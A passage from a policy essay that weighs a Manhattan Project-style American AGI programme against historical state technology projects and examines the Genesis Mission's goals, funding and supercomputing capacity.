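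That evidence has since reversed. Levin and Maas proposed six signs of a runway, and the clearest now is capital intensiveness, the extent to which progress depends on things money can buy, such as the chips that developers order in enormous quantities. Another sign is a known "production function", a measured relation between inputs and outputs. Developers have one for part of the problem. They can predict fairly well how much more accurately a model will predict text if they train it with ten times the compute, but they are much less able to predict when it will be able to do practical work such as running an accounts department.

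Feedback speed is similarly uneven. A computer can check a proof or a program in minutes, so a model can make thousands of attempts in a day, but the harm from a poor business decision may take a year to appear. There is less parallelism, meaning independent approaches to the same obstacle, than the number of companies suggests, because they mostly train similar kinds of model on similar chips. This gives less insurance against one approach failing than Oak Ridge's three methods of uranium separation did. The sign with the least support is a list of sub-problems that would add up to AGI if engineers solved them all. No such list is generally accepted, so a project manager would struggle to tell in year two whether the work was on schedule.

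The last sign is how people with inside information behave. Levin and Maas suggested watching for laboratories that suddenly attract much more money and for governments whose AI policy turns nationalistic. Both have happened, and the nationalistic turn is clearest in US export controls and requests for early access in 2026. This is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2020, because companies now also raise money to serve paying customers, which they would do even if AGI were far away.

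The 1932 objection seems to have lost much of its force, because money does buy progress in AI, at least for work that a computer can check. But the private sector is already spending that money. Levin and Maas pictured a sprint as having, very roughly, ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, which would put it effectively beyond private means. Berg and Ho's estimates imply that the largest American developer has about a fifth to a quarter of the country's AI compute, so pooling everyone's chips would fall short of a tenfold increase. A government that spent ten times that developer's share of the projected spending on Nvidia's hardware would need around 2% of GDP a year, four or five times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak.

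Levin and Maas also warned that if governments believe a runway exists, each may reason that its rival can sprint too, and may therefore start at once even though it is unsure of the science.

### The case for an Apollo programme

Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, wrote *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). They accept that the United States needs AGI but think the commission chose the wrong precedent. They want a public, civilian programme that would spread AI through society.

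Much of Chessen and Martell's argument is about trust. They argue that people adopt technology when they understand its risks and believe the benefits are greater, and that a secret military project would give people good reason for suspicion. Their example is American nuclear power, which by their count caused eleven deaths in seventy years but lost public support partly because people associated it with bombs. They also doubt that AGI would be a "wonder weapon". They expect it to be more like electricity, where the advantage goes to the country that uses it best. And China might win a contest to build the largest data centres and power stations, as it was planning 150 nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035.

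The proposed programme has seven aims. It would help small businesses adopt AI, through something like the agricultural extension offices that bring new methods to American farmers. It would support civilian uses such as personalised teaching and health care, and pay for technical approaches that companies neglect. It would also fund research on safety and security, build a national store of data (including records of how experts solve problems), expand energy production, and conduct diplomacy with China to avoid a militarised race.

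Chessen and Martell make a good case against secrecy, and the later testimony to Congress that China is competing mainly over the use of AI supports their emphasis on adoption. But Apollo is an odd model for their programme. NASA had one goal and a deadline, and its managers could reject anything that did not help to land a crew. The new technologies and scholarships that Chessen and Martell admire were by-products. Their programme has seven aims and no equivalent of the landing, so no one could say when it had succeeded, and each aim would have its own supporters in Congress. Spreading AI knowledge as widely as possible, as they propose, also conflicts with their aim of protecting expensive models from theft.

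Apollo's peaceful image did not end the contest with the Soviet Union, which secretly pursued its own Moon landing. A friendly label might make a race less dangerous, but a rival will still judge the programme by how its results could be used.

### Objections to nuclear comparisons

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) objects to the wider habit of treating AI as the new nuclear weapon. She thinks analysts have paid too little attention to three parts of the analogy: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. She finds the comparison partly useful for command. Just as an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, the heads of frontier developers can decide alone to release models that might eventually harm millions of people. Many Americans are uneasy about the president's sole authority to order a launch, and some members of Congress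 have proposed limiting it.

The likeness between nuclear weapons and AI models ends at release. A missile does its damage directly and within the hour, while a model does it later, when some of its users turn it to malicious ends. Nuclear weapons have no counterpart to giving the public a powerful tool, so rules about who may order a release cover only part of the danger. Gibbons concludes that the US government needs space and time to deal with the threats, which is close to the opposite of what a crash programme provides. If the state took over the developers and gave the release decision to one official, it would also move the problem of sole authority she describes without solving it.

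The historian Adam Tooze made a different complaint in a Financial Times column on 2 October 2026. *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026), his post about the column, argues that people turn to history when they are uncertain and find a story whose ending they already know. The Manhattan Project is comforting because it succeeded and its side won the war. In the column, he adds that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation. The danger to civilisation came with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s.

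Tooze thinks the main difference is who pays and who profits. The Manhattan Project was state industrial policy, run by officials, soldiers and scientists. AI grew out of search engines and advertising. Large technology companies first funded it with their own cash, but the money has increasingly come from Wall Street, so that "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" now drive it. He cites the commentator Esteban Actis's observation that stopping the bomb project in 1942 would not have disturbed the American economy, whereas stopping the AI boom in 2026 could bring it down.

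Tooze somewhat overstates the contrast. He writes in his own column that much of the money in the later nuclear arms race went to private contractors, who worked to keep Washington alarmed so that the race would continue. But his point about stopping matters for anyone designing a national project. The Manhattan Project had no shareholders, whereas a government that took over the leading AI developers would also take on their lenders and shareholders, who would lose money whenever it slowed down for safety.

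### The best reply

A defender of the comparison can concede most of this. The precedents may still show that a state can mobilise people and industry at great scale, do so quickly when leaders believe it is urgent, and do things companies cannot. Under Groves, the Manhattan Project went from a reorganised research effort to a working bomb in about three years, and NASA reached the Moon in eight. Both relied heavily on private contractors, so the present strength of companies does not rule out a similar project. Groves also built several expensive plants knowing that some might prove useless, which a company would find hard to justify to investors.

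Scale is the weakest part of the reply, now that companies can match Apollo's share of the economy. Urgency is stronger, but it depends on the disputed claim that someone else is about to build AGI first. State capacity is the strongest part. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team leading models, which means deliberately attacking them to find dangerous abilities. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters, with tools that no company has. VandeHei also reports that the administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several models. This supports a large role for the state, but the NSA has played that role without a national AGI project.

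### The cryptography dispute

The NSA's dealings with developers in 2026 test whether a state can keep private laboratories' discoveries secret. VandeHei reports that since the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government that their models were advancing faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute, and the NSA asked them to pause. Using more compute to solve such a problem is close to what Levin and Maas meant by buying progress, though this is only one narrow problem.

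VandeHei found it unclear whether they all did, but two people told Reuters that all three had, with Anthropic's work on hold since October and Google's since November (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, 2026).

The secret lasted for months. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes the roughly ten days of rumours that followed, which made disaster seem imminent. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The three offices saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to encryption that can resist quantum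 computers. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography protecting the internet. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates. They added that the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's recent public papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods behind much of the new quantum-resistant encryption.

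The government has therefore kept the methods secret so far, but not the discovery itself. Any laboratory with a strong model now knows that searching for such weaknesses is worth the effort, just as every government knew after Hiroshima that a bomb was possible. Unlike Groves, the government had to warn the public in order to protect it, because banks, browser makers and website operators will not replace their encryption unless someone tells them to.

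Secrecy also depended on the companies' cooperation, since officials learned of the findings because the companies reported them. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so silencing one would not have been enough. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slower research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She has a stake in the matter because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but two separate discoveries within months are good evidence for her view.

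It is not known whether spies already have the methods. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work, and the companies are responsible for their own security. The lack of any public sign of theft is weak evidence that none has happened, since Fuchs went undetected for years.

The NSA now wants firmer control. According to Reuters's sources, its proposals include security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, giving the agency a first look at any significant finding, and limits on what commercial users can ask models to do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the government is right to make such decisions about encryption, which he called a special case. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. In the 1990s, the government tried and failed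 to control the use and export of advanced encryption programs.

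## How other large state technology programmes turned out

Advocates cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo because both succeeded. This selection bias makes the two projects a poor guide to how often such programmes succeed. A fairer sample would include failed programmes, which are harder to find because the agencies that ran them rarely discuss them.

In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), Cohen, Noll and colleagues studied six American programmes: the supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor (which makes more nuclear fuel than it burns), solar cells and synthetic fuels. In Michaud's interview *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, Cohen said that only the satellites had been worth their cost, though she also counted solar cells as a technical success. She called the other four failures, because officials did not change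 course when the evidence turned against them. By 1975, the reasons for expecting a breeder industry had disappeared, yet the government spent another eight years trying to build a demonstration reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, and cut research to pay for it. Subcontractors across the country shared the work, so many members of Congress had a reason to keep the project going.

Six hand-picked programmes can't give a reliable success rate. They do show that a large project can outlive the case for it.

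### Estimating from similar projects

A reference class is a set of similar past projects whose results give a starting estimate for a new one. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes three steps for making this estimate. The forecaster chooses a class broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, finds out how its projects performed, and places the new project within the range of their results.

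Flyvbjerg illustrates the method with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once helped write a school curriculum in Israel. The team guessed it needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar groups had fared. He said about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

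The expert had the information but had not thought to use it. Flyvbjerg blames bad forecasts partly on this sort of optimism and partly on deliberate distortion by people competing for funds. He also concedes that a reference class is harder to choose when the technology is unfamiliar, and AGI is an extreme case. The closest members of its class are two state programmes of the 1980s, one American and one Japanese, that aimed at machine intelligence and did not achieve it. How they failed is more useful to know than the number of failures, which is weak evidence because two such programmes would both fail one time in four even if each had a 50% chance of success.

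### Strategic Computing, 1983–1993

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) spent just over $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme. The main history of the programme is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the work, then withdrew its funding, and never gave the two historians full access to its files, so their account is independent but incomplete.

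Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured the programme as a pyramid. Better chips would allow faster computers, which would run better AI software, and machine intelligence would emerge at the top. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress would pay only for products, so he added three applications with a timetable. *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that DARPA chose them to appeal to the armed services: robotic vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle management software for the Navy.

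The Navy got two working expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Speech recognition and language software met or exceeded their 1983 targets. A logistics program called DART helped move American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, and by some accounts it repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI in the programme. But computer vision fell far short, and DARPA cancelled both the vehicle and the pilot's associate. Nobody built the general-purpose expert system that Kahn's machine intelligence depended on.

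Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed because its parts never connected. Kahn wanted to follow whatever research looked promising, while Cooper wanted deliveries by set dates, and the official plan included both approaches without reconciling them. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, whom DARPA had hired to carry out the plan, all left within months of one another in 1985. The historians count at least eight attempts over the decade to impose a management scheme. Budget cuts followed in 1986 and 1987. By the end of the 1980s, officials had shifted the effort towards raw computing speed without telling Congress plainly that they had given up the original goal. The historians write that the programme's end in June 1993 went largely unnoticed.

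*ARPA and SCI*, a review of the history, offers another explanation, that many of the goals were premature. A sponsor needs to know which explanation is right, because better managers could fix poor management but not premature goals. The record fits the second explanation somewhat better. DARPA got good results in speech and poor ones in vision, with the same turnover and budget cuts, so the difficulty of the problem seems to have mattered more than the management. Roland and Shiman partly agree. They point out that Apollo's managers could connect components that already existed or were within reach, while DARPA's had to wait for people to invent them.

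The money could also have gone to other work. Bowen notes in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee developed the web in the same years with almost no funding. That comparison relies on hindsight, but DARPA had itself pioneered computer networks and still left them out of Strategic Computing until the late 1980s.

### The Fifth Generation project, 1982–1992

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982, after three years of study and more than a hundred committee meetings. The planners wanted computers that could reason from stored knowledge. They chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine works out what follows. The technical target was a prototype with a thousand processors, making between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second (Kahaner,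 1993, *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*).

Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project took eleven years instead of the planned ten and cost about ¥54 billion, which Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts to $417 million. According to Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*, the central institute had 90 members in the project's tenth year, and another 500 people worked on the project at companies.

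The engineers built parallel machines with about a thousand processors in all. Some programs sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors they used, which Uchida thought was probably a first for major AI software. One program proved open results in a branch of algebra. But the machines did not reason as people do, and hardly anyone wanted to buy them. Tech Monitor reported that most of the manufacturers built one-off prototypes and put none into production. A committee that MITI set up to assess the project rated the research highly but thought companies would not be able to sell it within a few years.

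According to Uchida, one practical obstacle was that the main software ran only on the project's own machines, while other researchers were buying ordinary workstations. Engineers finished a version fast enough for serious use on ordinary computers only in a two-year follow-on project, by which time the annual budget had fallen from ¥7.2 billion to ¥1.3 billion.

Japan's Fifth Generation project was carefully planned by most standards. *R&D History of the FGCS Project* describes three stages, each with a plan and budget that depended on the results of the previous one. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considered the plan the most valuable part of the project. Stage reviews are good for detecting slow progress but less likely to reveal that a project is heading in the wrong direction, particularly if reviewers measure progress in inferences per second.

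People still disagree about whether Japan's Fifth Generation project failed. A June 1992 New York Times article, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, said it had failed because the industry changed direction while Japan stayed on a course that had looked wise in 1982. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the goal was basic research for the world's benefit and never industrial competitiveness. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) credits the project with training a generation of researchers in fields where Japan had been weak.

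Nakamura and Shibuya are largely right about the commercial complaint, since the planning documents from around 1980 describe a move away from catching up with foreign industry. But they don't answer the other half of the criticism, which is that the planners also set out to overcome the limits of conventional computers and the project was overtaken by those computers.

American politicians saw the Japanese project as a serious threat, and Roland and Shiman find that this fear helped Strategic Computing win funding. Even some of the programme's supporters later said that the Japanese had been on the wrong path before the United States responded. A rival's large budget is therefore poor evidence that the rival is about to succeed.

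### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The US government began the Human Genome Project in October 1990, with partners abroad, to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. The plan allowed fifteen years and about $3 billion. Biologists already had a working method, so the task was to make it cheaper and use it on a large scale. Anyone could follow progress by counting the letters read, and the laboratories agreed that a finished stretch should have no more than one error in 10,000 letters.

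In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would sequence the human genome in three years for around a tenth of the Human Genome Project's budget. The public project was halfway through its schedule and had sequenced less than a tenth of the genome. Celera planned to break the whole genome into random fragments, read them and use computers to put them back in order, while the public laboratories first divided the DNA into large pieces whose positions they knew. Celera also planned to charge for access to its database.

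The leaders of the public project responded by concentrating the work in a few large centres and aiming for a rough draft first. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000. The public laboratories completed their version in April 2003, two years early and for about $2.7 billion in 1991 prices. The agreed definition of a finished sequence excluded some difficult regions, which stayed unread until 2022.

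Competition seems to have sped up the public genome project, whose managers brought their schedule forward only after Celera appeared. Celera may not have been able to manage alone, because it used the data that the public laboratories posted online every day. Even with a private rival, the government had a good reason to continue, which was to keep the genome free for everyone to use. It would be hard to justify an AGI project in the same way, because publishing the model weights would also give them to every rival state.

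### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to have 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine by January 2021. Officials backed six candidates based on three technologies and paid for manufacturing before the trials had finished. They also made advance purchases, promising to buy products that did not yet exist. Pfizer took no federal money for development but signed a $1.95 billion contract for 100 million doses, payable only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it.

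The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later, far faster than any earlier vaccine. Manufacturing and distribution lagged. About three million Americans had received a first dose by New Year, against a target of twenty million, and companies had released just over 60 million doses by the end of January. The programme had backed six candidates in case some failed, and two never won American authorisation.

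To speed up vaccine production, the government gave vaccine orders priority under the Defense Production Act, which also reduced the supply of medicine for other patients. In December 2020, Horizon Therapeutics announced a shortage of its thyroid eye disease drug because vaccine orders had taken its manufacturing slots. A DX rating for AGI would have similar effects on a larger scale.

Advance purchases appeal to governments because a government pays nothing if the product fails. But both sides must accept whoever judges whether the product works. For vaccines, that was the FDA, which had decades of experience in rejecting drugs that did not work, and nobody has comparable standing to judge AGI. A promised sale would also matter less to frontier developers, who already have plenty of customers, than it did to companies making a vaccine against a new disease.

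### Flyvbjerg's figures

Bent Flyvbjerg has assembled a database of more than 16,000 large projects. In *How Big Things Get Done*, Flyvbjerg and Gardner report that nearly 48% finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. The Wall Street Journal's *‘How Big Things Get Done’ Review* (2023) notes that businesses misjudge costs and risks as readily as governments do.

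*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares cost overruns across 11,011 projects, adjusted for inflation and measured from the final decision to invest. The average overrun was 1% for solar farms, 52% for defence projects, 60% for aerospace, 73% for information technology and 120% for nuclear power stations.

IT projects ran over budget by 73% on average, but only 18% of them overran by more than 50%. To produce that average, this group must have overrun by at least 176% on average, and by about 400% if the remaining projects came out on budget. A sponsor who adds 73% to an estimate has therefore allowed too much for a typical project and far too little for a disastrous one.

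These figures may not transfer to an AGI project. Almost half of the 11,011 projects are in IT and another fifth are roads, and there is no category for research programmes. Unlike AGI, roads are already known to be possible. The cost figures also don't measure the main risk in research, which is discovering nothing useful, because a programme that fails in this way has no overrun if it spends exactly its budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues add that the projects in their sample probably performed better than average, since organisations that keep good records tend to be better managed.

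The data are more useful for parts of a project. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that costs are most predictable when builders repeat one standard unit, as they do with solar cells. A data centre has thousands of identical racks of chips, but its building and power supply are less standard. A budget office could use the database to estimate construction costs and treat the research as a separate, much less certain item.

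### Conditions and warning signs

The warning signs in the table were visible before the outcome was clear. The two successful programmes had them too, so a warning sign is a reason to investigate and perhaps change the plan, as the genome laboratories did in 1998.

| | Strategic Computing | Fifth Generation | Human Genome Project | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main goal reached? | No | No | Yes, early | Vaccines yes, doses late |
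| Working method at the start | For some parts | For small programs | Yes, but slow and costly | Largely, from earlier vaccine research |
| Test of success | Dates for applications, none for intelligence | Processor count and speed | Letters read and error rate | FDA authorisation |
| Users waiting for the result | The armed services, for some parts | Few outside universities | Biologists everywhere | Almost everyone |
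| Early warning sign | All three founders gone by 1985 | Software tied to the project's own machines | Under a tenth finished at the halfway point | First deliveries far below target in December 2020 |

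## What the Genesis Mission does and does not do

The United States already has a programme that officials compare to the Manhattan Project. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission through Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The Energy Department runs it, and the department's national laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project. Anyone proposing an AGI project will have to explain whether it would build on Genesis, replace it or compete with it for money.

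### What the order requires

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, never mentions AGI. The order's formal purpose is to accelerate the use of AI for scientific discovery on "pressing national challenges". The closest it comes to AGI is a promise of "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", which could describe almost any work on AI.

The mission's best-known aim, to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, comes from the Department of Energy's launch press release and isn't in the order either. Eight months later, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described the aim as doubling the country's research output. Doubling output is easier because a government can pay more scientists, whereas doubling productivity requires twice the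 results from each scientist or dollar.

Darío Gil, the under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, directs the mission. He told Congress in December 2025 that he would judge it by computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, how well the models solve problems, and whether scientists adopt them (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). All four measures could improve without science moving any faster, and the Fifth Generation project's speed target had the same weakness.

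The order makes the energy secretary responsible for the work inside the department, while the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, coordinates the other agencies. The order gives neither official power over AI companies, which take part by agreement. The department must write the standard terms for these agreements, including who owns inventions from AI-directed experiments. If a company and a national laboratory train a model together on federal data, their agreement will determine who keeps the weights.

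The order set deadlines for the department but provided no money for the work. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 to identify computers it could use, 120 to choose the first data and models, and 240 to review laboratories where robots could run experiments. By day 270, which fell on 21 August 2026, it had to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of its research platform on at least one challenge. The secretary had to report to the president after a year.

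### How the platform works

The American Science and Security Platform links the department's supercomputers, data, models and laboratories. The national laboratories hold decades of measurements and simulation results, which staff have to clean and standardise before a model can learn from them. Researchers then use supercomputers to train models for a particular field, such as materials or fusion. The models suggest experiments, automated instruments carry them out, and the results go back into the data for the next round of training. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* calls this a "closed-loop" platform.

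Two programmes supply many of the Genesis Mission's shared resources. The American Science Cloud, which began with $40 million for four laboratories, will let researchers find data, models and computing time through one system. Argonne National Laboratory received $30 million for the Transformational AI Models Consortium, which makes models and tools that other teams can reuse.

One of the funded projects, MOAT-Core, applies the loop to particle accelerators. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads the project and will develop a shared system to design and run accelerators at several laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). An accelerator uses magnets to steer and focus a beam of particles, and poor settings blur or lose the beam. An AI system for this job would typically learn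 from past runs and supercomputer simulations to predict the beam that given settings would produce. It would then try promising settings on the real machine, within limits that protect the equipment, and measure the result. Measurements that differed from the prediction would be used in the next round of training. Physicists would get more hours of usable beam, but a system that did this job very well could still be unable to do unrelated tasks, such as translating a contract.

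Project teams also get general-purpose models from AI companies. A physicist might use a commercial model to write code and search the literature, and a specialised one to predict how the beam will behave.

### The first year

In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (PYMNTS, *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science*). In February 2026 it published 26 challenges, ranging from fusion power to digitising old nuclear records. It also set up the Genesis Mission Consortium for its partners. By July the consortium included all 17 national laboratories, five nuclear weapons plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organisations (Department of Energy, 2026).

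In March, the department offered $293 million for research, and it received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. Phase I awards give a small team $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months to test whether AI improves a particular piece of research. Phase II awards give larger teams $6 million to $15 million over three years.

On 22 July the Department of Energy chose 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a $60 million project on nuclear energy, four times the advertised maximum. Selection did not guarantee funding, because the department could still cancel during negotiations. In October the department added 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million and six Phase I awards. Its total for the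 year is 297 projects at 369 institutions.

In July the department also announced more than $800 million in commitments from consortium members. By November the figure was $2.5 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). Much of this is support in kind rather than cash. The July commitments included some direct funding, but also computing credits, access to models and scientific expertise. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) gives the example of Google's $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits. If companies value credits at the price they charge customers, as seems likely, the total overstates what their contributions cost them.

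### What the $5 billion counts

At the July summit, the White House announced more than $5 billion in "Federal commitments" to Genesis. The total covers research awards, future funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities, so it may include the value of things that agencies already own. The July awards came to about $300 million in all, but Skinner (2026) described the whole $5 billion as money for the 278 projects to share.

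The White House gave no breakdown by agency. The table lists the main parts officials have named, using figures from AIP and FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

| Agency | Sum | Purpose or timing |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | About $300 million | The 278 projects |
| Defense Department | More than $200 million, then more than $1.3 billion | Fiscal 2026, then fiscal 2027 |
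| National Science Foundation (NSF) | More than $400 million, plus $100 million | 20 test beds, plus datasets ready for AI |
| NASA | More than $100 million | An estimate for the next few years |

These sums total about $2.4 billion, less than half the announced amount, and more than half of that $2.4 billion depends on the 2027 defence budget. According to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, Kratsios told a House committee on the day of the summit that the $5 billion would come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Most of the $5 billion therefore seems to be existing research money with a new purpose.

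The clearest new money is $265 million from a budget law that Congress passed in July 2025, four months before Genesis existed. The law gave $150 million to the Energy Department for scientific AI and $115 million to its nuclear weapons agency. In December 2025, the department used some of this for its first Genesis awards, which totalled $320 million. Zhang found that the awards seemed to mix new work with programmes already planned, since the department had opened some of the competitions in 2024.

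Most Genesis funding comes out of the department's regular budget, according to *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank. Congress gave the department's Office of Science about $8.24 billion for fiscal 2026.

For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $7.14 billion for the Office of Science, a 13% cut. It separately requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum, largely for three AI supercomputers, Lux, Equinox and Solstice. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) explains that this money would come from funds Congress had already provided for hydrogen projects. AIP's *The Week of May 25, 2026* (2026) reported that the House Appropriations Committee instead backed a 1% increase for the Office of Science. IFP found that the House was unlikely to include the $1.2 billion.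 In mid-November, six weeks into the fiscal year, Congress had not settled the matter.

Gil has said that for Genesis to last, Congress needs to increase research funding and make the mission permanent by law (Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026)). Without such a law, a later president could end it by signing an order.

### Results and deadlines

The most tangible result so far is Lux, which the department brought online at Oak Ridge in less than a year. The laboratories had planned to have both Lux and Equinox running in 2026. In late November that year, the department described Lux as the mission's first AI supercomputer, which suggests that Equinox was not yet running.

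The list of challenges came out roughly on time, and in February Gil said that his teams were on track for the next deadlines (FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026)). Outsiders can't easily check the most important deadline, the demonstration due in August. The order does not require the department to publish the demonstration, and the wording "seek to demonstrate" allows for failure. The annual report goes to the president and does not have to be published either.

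Scientific results are harder to find. The department chose most of the teams only in July, so its anniversary examples are mostly of work that teams plan to do. GridFM 2.0, for instance, aims to simulate up to a billion scenarios for the electricity grid in 24 hours.

Better evidence should arrive in early 2027. Phase I teams must measure whether AI gives their research a real advantage, and the department decides after about six months whether each team may compete for a larger award. If almost every team passes, the test is probably too easy, and the department will have lost its best chance to drop weak projects before they gain supporters in Congress.

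### Too many goals

IFP supports Genesis but thinks Congress should fund it only after the department decides what it is for. "The Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26," its analysts write. They recommend choosing a few challenges with measurable outcomes. The nuclear energy challenge already has some, as it aims to halve the time reactor projects take and cut operating costs by more than half.

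IFP also wants the department to choose between solving the challenges and building a general platform for scientists. A nuclear clean-up project needs the data and staff of particular laboratories, while a general platform has to work for everyone, so doing both would strain the department. For the platform, IFP recommends concentrating on datasets, which the laboratories are unusually good at producing. Because companies already lead in scientific AI, the department would need a clear reason to build new models, such as offering open weights or using knowledge that only the laboratories have.

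The department has since expanded the list from 26 challenges to 33 instead of narrowing it. Nobody knows which sciences AI will help most, and small awards are a cheap way to find out. That is a reasonable case for funding many experiments at this stage, but not for a long list of challenges that are supposed to be national priorities. IFP expects that members of Congress whose local laboratories would lose out would resist narrowing the list.

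### The effect on other research

Many critics of Genesis like the idea but object to the science funding cuts proposed alongside it. The administration's 2027 budget would cut the NSF from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, welcomed the $293 million for Genesis research but warned that it could not replace the NSF, which funded decades of the work behind today's AI (Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). An NSF representative replied that the agency's work complements the Department of Energy's and that the two agencies' leaders coordinate it.

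The cuts could also damage Genesis directly, because its models need data. *White House Orders AI for Science* cites reports that the government has reduced its collection of weather and health data. The Energy Department's budget request would close a facility that measures the atmosphere and end most of its data management for Earth and environmental science. Yet one of the original Genesis challenges is to predict how much water will be available for energy production, and that supply depends partly on the weather.

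A more specific complaint is that the department is taking money from other scientists to pay for Genesis. A post on the company blog of Granted AI claims that the department cut some physics programmes by about a third in 2026 for this reason, although Congress had kept the overall budget fairly steady. A commercial blog is weak support for such a large claim. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil has disputed reports that his office diverts research funds. His denial is hard to test because Genesis has no separate budget line. Most of its money comes from the regular budget, so Genesis must displace other work unless the same scientists are doing the same work under a new name. Congress could resolve most of the dispute by demanding a table of each programme's budget before and after Genesis.

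### Computing power

According to a Department of Energy presentation from Idaho National Laboratory, the department's supercomputers can perform more than 4 zettaFLOPs, or 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, using about 230 megawatts of electricity. The figure is for low-precision arithmetic, which suits AI better than most scientific simulations. At that speed, training GPT-4 would take about an hour and a half and Grok 3 a little over a day, based on Berg and Ho's estimates of the computing each required. Real training runs take at least twice as long, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

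The department could not train a model that way. The total combines machines of different designs at several sites, which cannot easily work on one model together. It also probably includes computers that are not yet running. Nvidia said in 2025 that Equinox and Solstice would provide a combined 2.2 zettaFLOPs, about half the total. Scientists already use the older machines for other work, such as simulating nuclear weapons and the climate.

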